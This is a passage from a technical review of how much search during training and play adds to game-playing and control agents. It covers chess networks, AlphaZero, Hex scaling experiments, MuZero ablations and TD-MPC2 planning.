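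The fine-tuning ran 1,024 games at once and made one small adjustment to the network after each round of moves. The penalty that kept the network from abandoning promising moves was

β · Σ π₀(a) · log(π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀ is the original network's policy, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π₀ gave a move a probability of 0.3 and π cuts it to 0.001, that move adds about 1.7 to the sum. Cutting a move from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only 0.05, so unlikely moves can become even rarer with little penalty. The more common *entropy bonus* rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones.

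The team also varied how randomly the network chose moves during training. In the fixed setting, the network always sampled from its policy, while in the adaptive setting it chose moves less randomly when it predicted the game's result with high confidence.

| Version | Puzzles solved | Elo change |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.85% | 0 |
| No penalty, fixed randomness | 94.04% | −0.5 |
| Penalty above, fixed randomness | 94.72% | +16.6 |
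| Penalty above, adaptive randomness | 94.87% | +11.7 |
| Entropy bonus, adaptive randomness | 94.90% | −5.8 |

The rating changes are uncertain by about 8 Elo points either way. No single version achieved both the one-percentage-point gain on puzzles and the 17-point Elo gain. Most of the progress was on longer tactics. With the penalty and adaptive randomness, accuracy on forced checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, while the original network already solved nearly all mates in one or two.

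Self-play mostly corrected near misses, in which imitation had already placed the right move near the top. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and the version with the penalty and adaptive randomness got 1,595 of these right. It solved about 41% of the positions where the original had given the solution a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05 and none of the 186 where the original had ranked the solution sixth or lower.

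Much of the improvement may have come from information already in the network. The network estimates the value of the position after each move, and training used these estimates to correct the policy. In one puzzle, the value estimate rated a queen sacrifice as a certain win, while the policy ranked it third. An agent that compared values one move ahead would have found the sacrifice without further training. On the ChessBench puzzles, fine-tuning produced about a third of the improvement that one-ply lookahead gives the same network. It added at most 17 Elo points, compared with 92 for lookahead.

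The experiment shows that a searchless network can improve slightly on its imitation of a search. It does not show that the network can surpass its teacher, Leela's 600-node search, because the team compared the new versions only with the original network playing alone. The network had also learned both its policy and its value estimate from games played with search.

The small gain doesn't establish a limit either. Training covered only about two million moves, and the penalty was designed to keep the policy near the original. A longer run with a weaker penalty might find new moves, but it might also collapse. Without any penalty, the network came to put 99.9% of its probability on a single line from the opening position.

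### Learning board games from scratch without search

For years, agents trained with search did better in experiments. Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration, which uses search during training, with REINFORCE, which makes moves more likely after wins and less likely after losses. In Hex, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and more steadily. Both methods started from a network already trained to imitate a search, so the REINFORCE agent had also learned partly from search.

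Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, removed search completely. Their agent, KLENT, starts with random weights and learns only from self-play. One network outputs both a policy π and an estimated value Q for every legal move. In each position, the agent computes an improved policy

π′(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + β·log π(a)) / (α + β))

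and plays a move drawn from it. The network then trains to match π′, much as AlphaZero's network trains to match the visit counts. Raising β keeps the new policy closer to the old one, and raising α keeps it more varied.

Suppose a policy gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3, and Q is 0 for A and 0.1 for B on a scale from −1 to 1. With the team's settings of α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, the improved policy makes B about 1.3 times as likely as A. A search could make the same correction after examining positions that follow each move, whereas KLENT relies on values it has learned from earlier games. The training targets for those values mix the final result with the network's estimates of later positions in the same game, which makes them less noisy than results alone.

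The team tested KLENT on 9×9 Go, Hex, Othello, 5×5 Gardner chess, and a small version of shogi. In the main test, every agent played without search, including those trained with it. Averaged over the five games, KLENT needed 75 million simulated positions in training to win half its games against a fixed set of opponents, while the best search-trained method needed 300 million. KLENT's advantage was largest in Go and Hex, which have many legal moves to search. In Gardner chess, it was roughly level with the search-trained agents.

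In 9×9 Go, KLENT won 80% of its games after 400 million simulated positions. AlphaZero won 39% when trained with eight simulations per move, which was about its most efficient setting. On the full 19×19 board, with a larger network, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero. These win rates come from games against particular trained networks, so they don't convert into human ranks or chess ratings.

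Unlike KLENT, several methods without search barely learned 9×9 Go, and two of them never won more than 1% of their games. Removing either KLENT's pull towards the old policy or its encouragement of variety also made it do worse. Earlier attempts to learn board games without search may therefore have failed because their training methods were unstable, not because the games require search.

It is unclear whether this approach could match AlphaZero at full strength. Ota and colleagues measured how efficiently the agents learn, and they caution that search may still perform better with thousands of GPUs. They did not test full-size chess, where ChessBench, Chessformer and DiffuSearch all learned from a teacher that used search.

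## Comparing the same network with and without search

The most direct way to measure how much search during play adds to an agent's strength is to test one trained network with and without it. Programs like AlphaZero allow this because the network that guides the search can also choose moves by itself. Both versions have the same weights, so any difference in strength comes from the search.

### Ratings in Go and chess

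Search makes a large difference in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports ratings for AlphaGo Zero after 40 days of training. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185. Without search, playing the move with the highest probability from its network, it was rated 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. No practical match could measure such a gap directly, so it has to be estimated from games against programs of intermediate strength, assuming that rating differences add up.

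Comparisons with older programs better show how well the network plays alone. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 in the same tournament. The AlphaGo Zero network should score about 37 points in 100 games against it, although AlphaGo Fan searched using 176 GPUs. Against AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016, the network should score about two. These ratings come from games between programs, so they don't give the network a human rank.

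The gaps in chess are smaller but still large. Ruoss and colleagues included AlphaZero and Leela in their tournament, each with and without search:

| Network | Policy alone | Values one move ahead | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In 100 games against the searching version of itself, AlphaZero's network should score about two points with its policy and six with one-move lookahead. Leela's should score about four and seven. Search raised the share of puzzles solved from 56% to 96% for AlphaZero's policy and from 89% to nearly 100% for Leela's.

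These figures understate what a full search adds, because 400 simulations are very few. AlphaZero would finish 400 simulations in 5 milliseconds at its published speed of 80,000 positions a second.

The gap also depends on the opponents. When Ruoss and colleagues had Leela play against bots on Lichess, its policy reached 2224 and its 400-simulation version 2620, a gap of 396 points compared with 566 in the tournament. One possible reason is that the tournament included several versions of the same network. An opponent that evaluates positions the same way but looks further ahead may be especially good at exploiting the network's mistakes.

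MCTS also makes much better use of its evaluations than one-move lookahead does. Looking one move ahead raised the number of evaluations from one to about 30 and gained AlphaZero 215 points. Using MCTS with 400 evaluations was a smaller proportional increase, but it gained another 478 points. One reason is that MCTS uses few evaluations on bad moves. The comparison is only approximate, because the two searchless versions use different outputs of the network.

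Even a small search can correct many of a good policy's mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues found that when the Chessformer network chose a wrong move in a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. In those cases, a search only has to rank the second move above the first.

### How the gain changes with more search

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the same network across a much wider range of searches. The network has only 6.3 million parameters. Braun trained it from random weights by self-play with search, which took two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards and cost $43.20 in rental. The finished program played matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move.

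| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Expected points in 100 games against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69 |

Search added 1,593 rating points, and half of that came from the first 100 searches. The policy alone would score about one point in 10,000 games against the version with 100,000 searches, which takes an estimated five seconds or less per move.

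The individual gains are uncertain because each match had only 100 games and the estimated rating depended on the opponent. Braun tested each version against Stockfish at two limits. At 100 searches, the results implied a rating of 2,328 against one opponent and 2,456 against the other. The table uses the rating from whichever match was closer. With only the easier opponents, the last tenfold increase in searches adds 179 points instead of 137, but the gains still shrink at every step after the first.

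Part of this decline may reflect how the larger searches were run and how often games were drawn, more than the value of looking further ahead. To save time, the larger searches examined up to 16 lines of play at once, so each line had to start without the results of the others. Draws also rose from 24 in 100 games for the policy alone to 56 for the largest search. When most games end in draws, even a real improvement in play changes the score only a little.

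The gains from more search seem to last longer in Go. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, reports that doubling the search still added about 200 Elo to its final model. If that rate held, a tenfold increase would add about 660 Elo, far more than Braun's program gained from its last two tenfold increases combined.

Whether such gains matter depends on the opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines above a certain strength can already beat any human, so further improvement doesn't change the result. An agent meant to beat people could therefore lose several hundred points from the top of Braun's table with no practical effect, but losing all 1,593 would matter.

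Search also helps language models play chess. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text descriptions of positions in chess, Hex and two other games. In a single call, the model can list the legal moves with their estimated values and choose one. The team then used the same model to guide MCTS and to predict the position after each move, so the search didn't need a separate program to apply the rules. With search, the model was substantially stronger and reached what the team calls grandmaster level while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

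Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a search tree as text, up to three levels deep, before giving its answer. In one position, writing out the tree led the model to the only winning move, although its direct evaluation had preferred another. It played better with larger trees. This is another borderline case because no outside program runs the search, but anyone can read the alternatives the model compared.

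### Whether better networks need search less

If a stronger policy needs less correcting, search should add less to it. The chess tournament is consistent with this. Leela's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, but its lead fell to 388 when each engine used 400 simulations. The Chessformer results show a similar pattern. Chessformer's policy alone rates 278 points above that of an older Leela network, while Monroe and colleagues report that the full engine with search gained just over 100 points, which was enough to win major tournaments against Stockfish. But these two figures come from different tests, and frequent draws between top engines probably reduced the gain with search.

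In Braun's tests with small networks that learned to copy larger ones, by contrast, the larger network's lead grew as both searched more, perhaps because better guidance and more accurate values made its searches more effective. With the final pair of networks, the lead was 417 points at 10,000 searches and 378 at 100,000, a difference well within the margin of error. So a better network may reduce the need for search in some cases, but this is not a general rule.

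Comparing the same network with and without search is biased, because developers choose networks that work well with search. Search requires many quick evaluations, which favours small, fast networks. An agent that evaluates only one position per move could use a much larger network. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest ChessBench network, which reached a rating of 2299 in the same tournament by looking one move ahead. That is 307 points above AlphaZero's network using the same method, although the ChessBench network's training also differed, because it learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

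In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) give another reason to think that the networks in these comparisons were small. They trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters, to find the best network size for a given amount of training compute. If their results carry over to chess and Go, AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero could have used networks up to 100 times larger for the same training compute and become stronger. They warn that the games and network designs differ, and note that smaller networks need less compute during play.

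In one of Braun's experiments, the same amount of arithmetic gave about the same strength whether it went into a larger network or a larger search. A student network with about 474,000 parameters, one-thirteenth as many as its teacher, was 291 Elo weaker when both used 64 searches. It matched the teacher when it used 850 searches to the teacher's 64, about 13 times as many. But building the search tree also takes time, so in the time the teacher needed for 64 searches, the student completed only 186 and was still 166 Elo weaker.

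Putting all the computation into one large network may not work as well as combining a network with search. Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same computation per move, so larger networks could run fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks fell below the trend. With more computation per move, this happened at a larger network size. The best agents therefore combined a fairly large network with some search. The experiment left out agents that could run fewer than two simulations per move, so it did not test play without search.

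Training could bias the comparison in either direction. Miłosz and colleagues gained only about 17 points from fine-tuning, which suggests that learning to guide a search only slightly weakens a chess network's play without search. But using search in training may have raised these networks' searchless ratings.

### Jones's experiments in Hex

Jones studied how much extra training would make up for the absence of search. Jones chose Hex for the experiments because its rules are simple and its difficulty is easy to adjust by changing the board size.

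The roughly 200 agents trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and searched 64 nodes per move. Their networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and their training runs varied in length. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and had snapshots for the same board size play 1,024 games against each other.

Jones fixed the rating scale by assigning a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Weaker agents have negative ratings. The best agents won about half their games against MoHex, so their play was perfect or nearly perfect.

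For each board size, Jones took the strongest agent at each level of training compute and fitted a curve to the results. Between random and perfect play, the curve is

Elo = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board. Tenfold more training therefore adds about 500 Elo. Making the board one row and one column larger costs 430 points, and earning them back takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times as much training. On the 9×9 board, the curve reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations. An efficient run could get there in just under three hours on one graphics card.

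By this curve, an agent with twice as much training as its opponent should win about 70% of its games. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it with a simple guessing game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws a numbers and the other draws b, each of the a + b numbers is equally likely to be the highest. The first player therefore wins with probability

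a / (a + b)

With twice as many draws, that equals 2/3. The Elo formula gives the same value if each player's rating is 400·log₁₀ of its number of draws.

Independent random attempts thus gain 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this rate as a reference line for language-model agents. A steeper curve means that extra compute helps more than additional independent attempts would. Training in Hex is somewhat steeper, at about 500. Search in Braun's chess program gains 798 points over the first two tenfold increases, which is almost exactly the reference rate. The rate then rises to 469 points per tenfold increase before falling to 189 and then 137.

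### Replacing search with training

On the 9×9 board, Jones tested snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes per move. Larger searches made each snapshot stronger, up to a point. With ten times more training, a snapshot needed about 15 times less computation during play to reach the same strength.

To reduce the search by a factor of k, an agent therefore needs about 10^(log k / log 15) times as much training. Replacing a 64-node search with a single evaluation means reducing it by a factor of 64:

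10^(log 64 / log 15) = 10^1.54 ≈ 34

At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training, 34 times more training adds about 770 points. This is also a rough estimate of the gain from a 64-node search over a single evaluation in Hex. Braun's chess network gained a similar 798 points from 100 searches, though the games and rating scales differ.

A rough calculation gives the number of moves an agent would have to play before dropping search saved as much computation as the extra training used. Suppose an agent took 10^15 operations to train, which by Jones's curve gives a rating of about −620 on the 9×9 board. Its searchless replacement would need another 3.3 × 10^16 operations of training. If each network evaluation takes 500,000 operations, a size that Jones found large enough for perfect play, dropping 63 evaluations saves about 3 × 10^7 operations per move, so the savings would equal the extra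 training after about a billion moves.

This calculation assumes that the network stays the same size. Jones's exchange rate compares total computation, so if some of the extra training goes into a larger network, each evaluation takes more computation and the reduction in computation per move is smaller. For the strongest agents, the calculation also extrapolates beyond the experiment. Perfect play with a 64-node search already takes about 1.6 × 10^16 operations of training, and 34 times that exceeds the largest training runs, which used about 10^17.

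### Why the rate may not hold in other games

The Hex exchange rate may not hold for chess or Go. Agents soon reach perfect play on a small 9×9 Hex board, after which neither training nor search can help, so the rate comes from a fairly narrow range of strength. Chess and Go programs keep improving over a much wider range, and nobody knows how far the best ones are from perfect play.

If Jones's rate extended to AlphaGo Zero, replacing its search with a single network evaluation would take about 2,500 to 4,500 times more training. On the same hardware, 40 days of training would become roughly 270 to 500 years. This estimate assumes that the search runs 10,000 to 20,000 simulations in five seconds. An earlier version ran 1,600 in about 0.4 seconds, which would be 20,000 in five seconds, but the final network was twice as deep and may have managed only half as many. Once an agent uses no search,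 further training can make it stronger but can't reduce the computation per move unless the network shrinks.

Training may also stop helping long before it makes up for the lack of search. Near the end of Braun's training run, 28 tests over about nine hours showed an average improvement of only three Elo from the first half of the tests to the second. Continuing with a larger network didn't produce a clear gain either. Braun expects substantial progress to require changes such as a much larger network, deeper search during self-play or more varied training games. Jones's curve avoids this problem by using the best agent of any size at each level of compute, but a developer who keeps training one network may not be able to match that curve.

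The return on training also varies between games. Neumann and Gros describe it with an exponent α, where an agent with training compute C₁ has an expected score against one with C₂ of

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

Tenfold more training compute adds 400·α Elo, where α is the scaling exponent. Neumann and Gros found an exponent of 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, which means 220 Elo per tenfold increase, and calculated about 1.3 for Jones's Hex agents. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute should score about 59 points in 100 games of Connect Four and 71 in Hex. The reason for the difference is unknown, but it may come from the games or from how the networks were scaled, since Jones made them both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

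The amount of training needed to replace search depends heavily on how quickly Elo rises with training. Gaining 770 Elo takes about 34 times more training at the Hex rate, but about 3,000 times more at the Connect Four rate. The second figure isn't an estimate for Connect Four itself, because a 64-node search may be worth much more or less than 770 Elo in that game.

Larger networks can even make an agent worse. A later study, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), trained agents on checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger, so the agents had not reached perfect play. The researchers trace the decline to the structure of the two games. Many different games of checkers or Oware end in the same few positions, so these positions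 appear often in the training data. Larger networks predicted the outcomes of these positions better but got worse at early positions, which matter more for winning.

Scaling curves can also change slope without reversing direction. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of predicting the performance of large models from smaller ones. A formula that joins several trends with different slopes gave the best predictions on about 69% of image-classification tasks, while the next best formula, without such breaks, was best on 14%. If the curves for game agents also change slope, an exchange rate that holds for small training runs may change in larger ones.

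*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) studied agents that act alone and fitted the same kind of straight line as in Hex, with Elo rising in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. It rated these agents by comparing the scores of each pair and counting the higher score as a win. This trend alone doesn't determine how much training can replace a given amount of search, which also depends on how much search adds at each level of strength.

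Researchers have made similar estimates for language models, where the extra computation usually goes into longer written reasoning or repeated attempts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws partly on Jones and suggests that using ten times more computation per task often helps as much as three to ten times more training. Jones's rate implies about seven times. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, gives a more recent comparison. To score 70% on a test of graduate-level science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens of output instead of 111,300, or 14 times as many. That is close to the factor of 15 in Hex, but it may be a coincidence. A token from the less-trained model may also take less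 computation to produce, which would make the ratio in computation smaller than 14.

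## Ablation experiments: when planning helps a learning agent

Turning off search in a trained AlphaZero network shows what search adds during play. It doesn't show how much search helped the network learn. Match records can't separate these two effects, but researchers can do so with an ablation experiment, in which they train several versions of an agent with different components removed and compare their scores.

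The most thorough ablations use MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which can search in video games and control tasks as well as board games.

### How MuZero searches without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions that train together:

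- **Representation**, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t), turns what the agent has observed, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a *hidden state*, an array of numbers.
- **Dynamics**, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k), takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction**, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k), gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

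To choose an action, MuZero applies h once to the real situation and then runs MCTS over hidden states. Each simulation uses g to add a state to the tree and f to evaluate it. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its games.

The same search supplies the training targets. MuZero stores its games along with the search's visit counts. In training, it takes a stretch of a stored game, computes the hidden state at the start and feeds in the next five actions that it really took. At each step k it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted policy with the search's visit shares π, and the predicted value with a target z:

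L = Σ_k [ℓ_r(u, r^k) + ℓ_v(z, v^k) + ℓ_p(π, p^k)] + c·‖θ‖²

Here u is the real reward, each ℓ measures one kind of error, and the last term penalizes large weights. In board games, z is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there z is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's own estimate ν of what follows, with later amounts discounted by γ:

z_t = u_(t+1) + γ·u_(t+2) + … + γ⁹·u_(t+10) + γ¹⁰·ν_(t+10)

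The model's hidden state only has to contain information that helps predict rewards, values and policies, because no term in the training loss compares that state with the real board or screen.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which plays without search. Search during play helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its thinking time rose from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. In Atari, the average score levelled off at about 100 simulations, and the policy did well even without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training, and that the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go.

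### Removing search from MuZero one use at a time

To find where MuZero's search matters, Hamrick and colleagues tested it on eight tasks. These included the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, as well as Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with randomly generated mazes. Two more tasks, 9×9 Go and Sokoban, seem to require planning. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. In the other three, which are simulated control tasks, the agent must swing up and balance a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), run (Cheetah), or stand (Humanoid).

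The team compared five versions of the agent, setting the score of an untrained network to 0% and that of full MuZero to 100%. The simplest version, which looked only one step ahead to make its training targets and always acted from its policy, had a median score of 46.7% across the tasks. It still used the model a little, so it isn't quite model-free. Using the full search only for training targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7%. With both, the median was 90.3%, although the agent ran no search at test time. Full MuZero, which also searches at test time, scored 9.7 points higher.

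| Task | Both, no search at test time | Search for targets only | Search for training actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | −0.1 | 27.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5 | 48.8 | 34.5 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 77.3 | 86.2 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 69.4 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 46.0 | 57.7 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 67.6 | 104.9 |
| Hero | 100.3 | 91.9 | 109.4 |

During training, search helped by choosing the agent's actions and by producing its learning targets, and the importance of each depended on the task. In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing when search only chose its actions, but reached 69.4% when search only produced its targets. In Minipacman, using search to choose actions was enough, and using it for targets as well made the agent slightly worse. One possible reason is that the ghosts move partly at random, while MuZero's model predicts a single future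 for each action.

Removing search at test time reduced the agent's score by two thirds in Acrobot and almost half in Go, but by no more than about 12% in any other task. The median therefore does not reflect the two large losses.

The loss in Acrobot is surprising because balancing a pendulum seems to require only quick reactions. The loss may come from how the policy learned rather than from the task. TD-MPC2, a newer agent that also plans, scored 595 on a version of Acrobot with its planner and 551 with its policy alone. But the two experiments differ in more than the agent, since Hamrick and colleagues gave rewards only rarely and limited the agent to five strengths of push.

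Normalized scores can also make a loss look small when a task is nearly solved. In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97% of puzzles and the version without test-time search solved 85%. That is a drop of 12 percentage points, but the failure rate rose fivefold, from 3% to 15%.

In Go, the win rate against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, fell from 72% to 40%, equivalent to a drop of about 230 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero lost 2,130 points on the full board when it played without search. Hamrick and colleagues used a smaller board, a small network and only 150 simulations per move, so their result probably understates the value of search in top-level Go. Their other tasks have no opponent looking for the policy's mistakes, and most are nearly deterministic with little hidden information. The 90.3% median is therefore a poor guide to how much strength StarCraft or chess agents would lose.

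### How much search training needs

Hamrick and colleagues also varied the search used in training and measured how well the resulting policy played without search. Limiting the search tree to two steps made little difference in most tasks, and gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but hurt performance in Minipacman.

Careful exploration deep in the tree mattered only in Go. In the other tasks, the search could compare different first actions and then follow the policy's suggestions, which needs no tree and is much easier to run in parallel.

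More simulations improved policies up to a point, then made them worse in many of the tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per action were sometimes enough to learn well. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found something similar with six simulations, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

These results fit the success of searchless agents in real-time games. If a shallow comparison of actions provides most of the training signal in a task, a method that estimates each action's value directly may be able to replace it. Go was the exception in almost every test, so this argument is weakest for games like Go, where people most associate skill with calculation.

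### Why planning with an inaccurate model helps little

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether longer searches help by giving trained agents up to 625 simulations per action at test time, on every task except Go. Normal search beat no search by 7.4 percentage points, but 625 simulations scored 4.7 points below normal search. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised the score by only about two points in the median task, but in Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled. Part of that gain was unfair, because the simulator includes information the player doesn't have about when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

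In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero on the balancing task Cart Pole, a Lunar Lander game and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards its learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the real ones. Predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, even for the agent's usual behaviour. Errors were also larger for sequences the agent rarely chose, because the model had seen few examples of them.

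This limits what planning can add. A planner can improve on a policy only by choosing different actions, and the model is least reliable for those actions. Suppose the policy's usual plan is worth 55 points, and the model estimates this correctly because the plan is familiar. Nine unfamiliar plans are worth 50 each, but the model's estimates of them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate has a 69% chance of falling below 55. The chance that all nine do is 0.69⁹, or about 4%, so a planner that picks the highest estimate will switch to a worse plan about 96% of the time.

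MuZero reduces this problem by using its policy to guide the search. To test the learned model by itself, He and colleagues turned off MuZero's value network during the search. When they also removed the policy's guidance, so that the search tried all actions equally, planning with the model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the guidance, planning improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than it did with the real rules, and it did not improve on the policy in Breakout. The complete agent, which includes the value network, gained substantially from planning in all three games.

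Even a perfect model can't make up for bad value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn, ignores the policy and keeps the highest value it finds. Scores fell sharply even when the search used the real simulator instead of a learned model. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations amount to one-ply lookahead, and this did much worse than the policy alone. In chess, however, one-ply lookahead made AlphaZero's and Leela's networks stronger. The likely reason is that MuZero's value function had large errors in positions its policy avoids.

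Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the model and the value function are both perfect and search still fails. An agent has to walk along a chain, where one of A actions moves it forward and every other action ends its chances of a reward. If it tries m random sequences of n actions, the probability that at least one is right throughout is

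1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m

If a planner samples 1,000 random action sequences, with ten actions available at each step, its chance of trying a particular sequence is 63% for three steps but one in ten million for ten. The agent would do better to look one step ahead and rely on its value function. A good policy makes the search far more efficient by narrowing it to likely actions, but much of the action selection then comes from the policy.

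Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps agents in unfamiliar situations by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then putting them in new ones. Planning with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but agents using it still scored far below those trained directly on the new kind of maze. The search had poor guidance because the policy and value function had not adapted to the new mazes, and if they had adapted, the agent might not have needed the search.

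### Dreamer and TD-MPC

Some later agents that learn a model of their environment, such as those in the Dreamer family, use it only in training. They practise on sequences of events that the model generates, which is called background planning. The finished agent acts from its policy alone, without search.

TD-MPC2 instead plans at every step, using model predictive control. According to Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, it chooses an action as follows:

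1. It samples 512 sequences of three actions. The policy proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random variations around the previous plan.
2. Its model predicts the result of each sequence, and the agent scores it by r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·Q, where the r's are predicted rewards and Q is the estimated value of what follows.
3. It samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats this for six rounds.
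4. It carries out the first action of the final plan and starts again.

This takes 9,216 evaluations of the model per action. Spieler and Behnke measured how a trained agent performs when it skips this planning and just follows its policy. They ran the same test on BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2, using eight tasks from each of three benchmarks: DeepMind Control (simulated bodies and animals), HumanoidBench (a humanoid robot), and Meta-World (a robot arm).

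| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2, policy only | BMPC | BMPC, policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, mean score | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench, mean score | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |
| Meta-World, success rate | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

TD-MPC2 depends heavily on its planner. On a humanoid walking task, removing the planner cut its score from 899 to 142, while BMPC scored 917 with its planner and 930 without it.

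In *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed BMPC after finding that TD-MPC2's policy performed far worse than its planner on hard tasks, such as making a humanoid or a dog run, but about as well on the simpler task of making a two-legged walker run. The main difference between the two systems is how their policies learn. TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions that its value function rates highly, while BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner, which is expert iteration applied to continuous control. BMPC also learns its value function differently, so imitation may not explain the whole improvement.

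A large drop in performance after removing a planner is therefore weak evidence that a task needs planning at test time. TD-MPC2's policy mainly has to provide useful starting points for the planner, which compensates for the policy's weaknesses. A policy trained to act without a planner could do much better.

On HumanoidBench, though, even BMPC lost almost half its mean score without planning. About three quarters of that loss came from one task, Reach, but the policy alone also did worse on most of the others. The Meta-World result, in which planning seems to hurt, is less certain. Spieler and Behnke trained three agents per task, and each nearly always succeeded or always failed, so the success rates amount to 14 successful agents out of 24 with planning and 20 without.

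A small search can be enough if the policy is good. Spieler and Behnke's planner starts from five sequences that the policy proposes and adjusts each once, which takes 15 model evaluations. With BMPC's policy, it scored 874 on HumanoidBench, more than the planner that used 9,216 evaluations. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it scored only 379, half of what the larger search achieved.

Adding the planner to a Dreamer agent raised its scores on all four tasks tested, including from 751 to 836 on Cheetah Run and from 182 to 298 on Hopper Hop, where a one-legged robot has to hop. The planner apparently also made training more efficient, so these gains probably don't come only from planning at test time.

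Whether planning helps also depends on the agent that uses it. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that learns a model to improve its internal representation but never plans with it. MR.Q got worse on 16 of 17 tasks. The same planner helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of 12 DeepMind Control tasks, but on only one of five tasks in the Gym benchmark. On that task, HalfCheetah, in which a robot learns to run, planning raised TD-MPC2's score by about 6,500 points and lowered MR.Q's by about 8,400.

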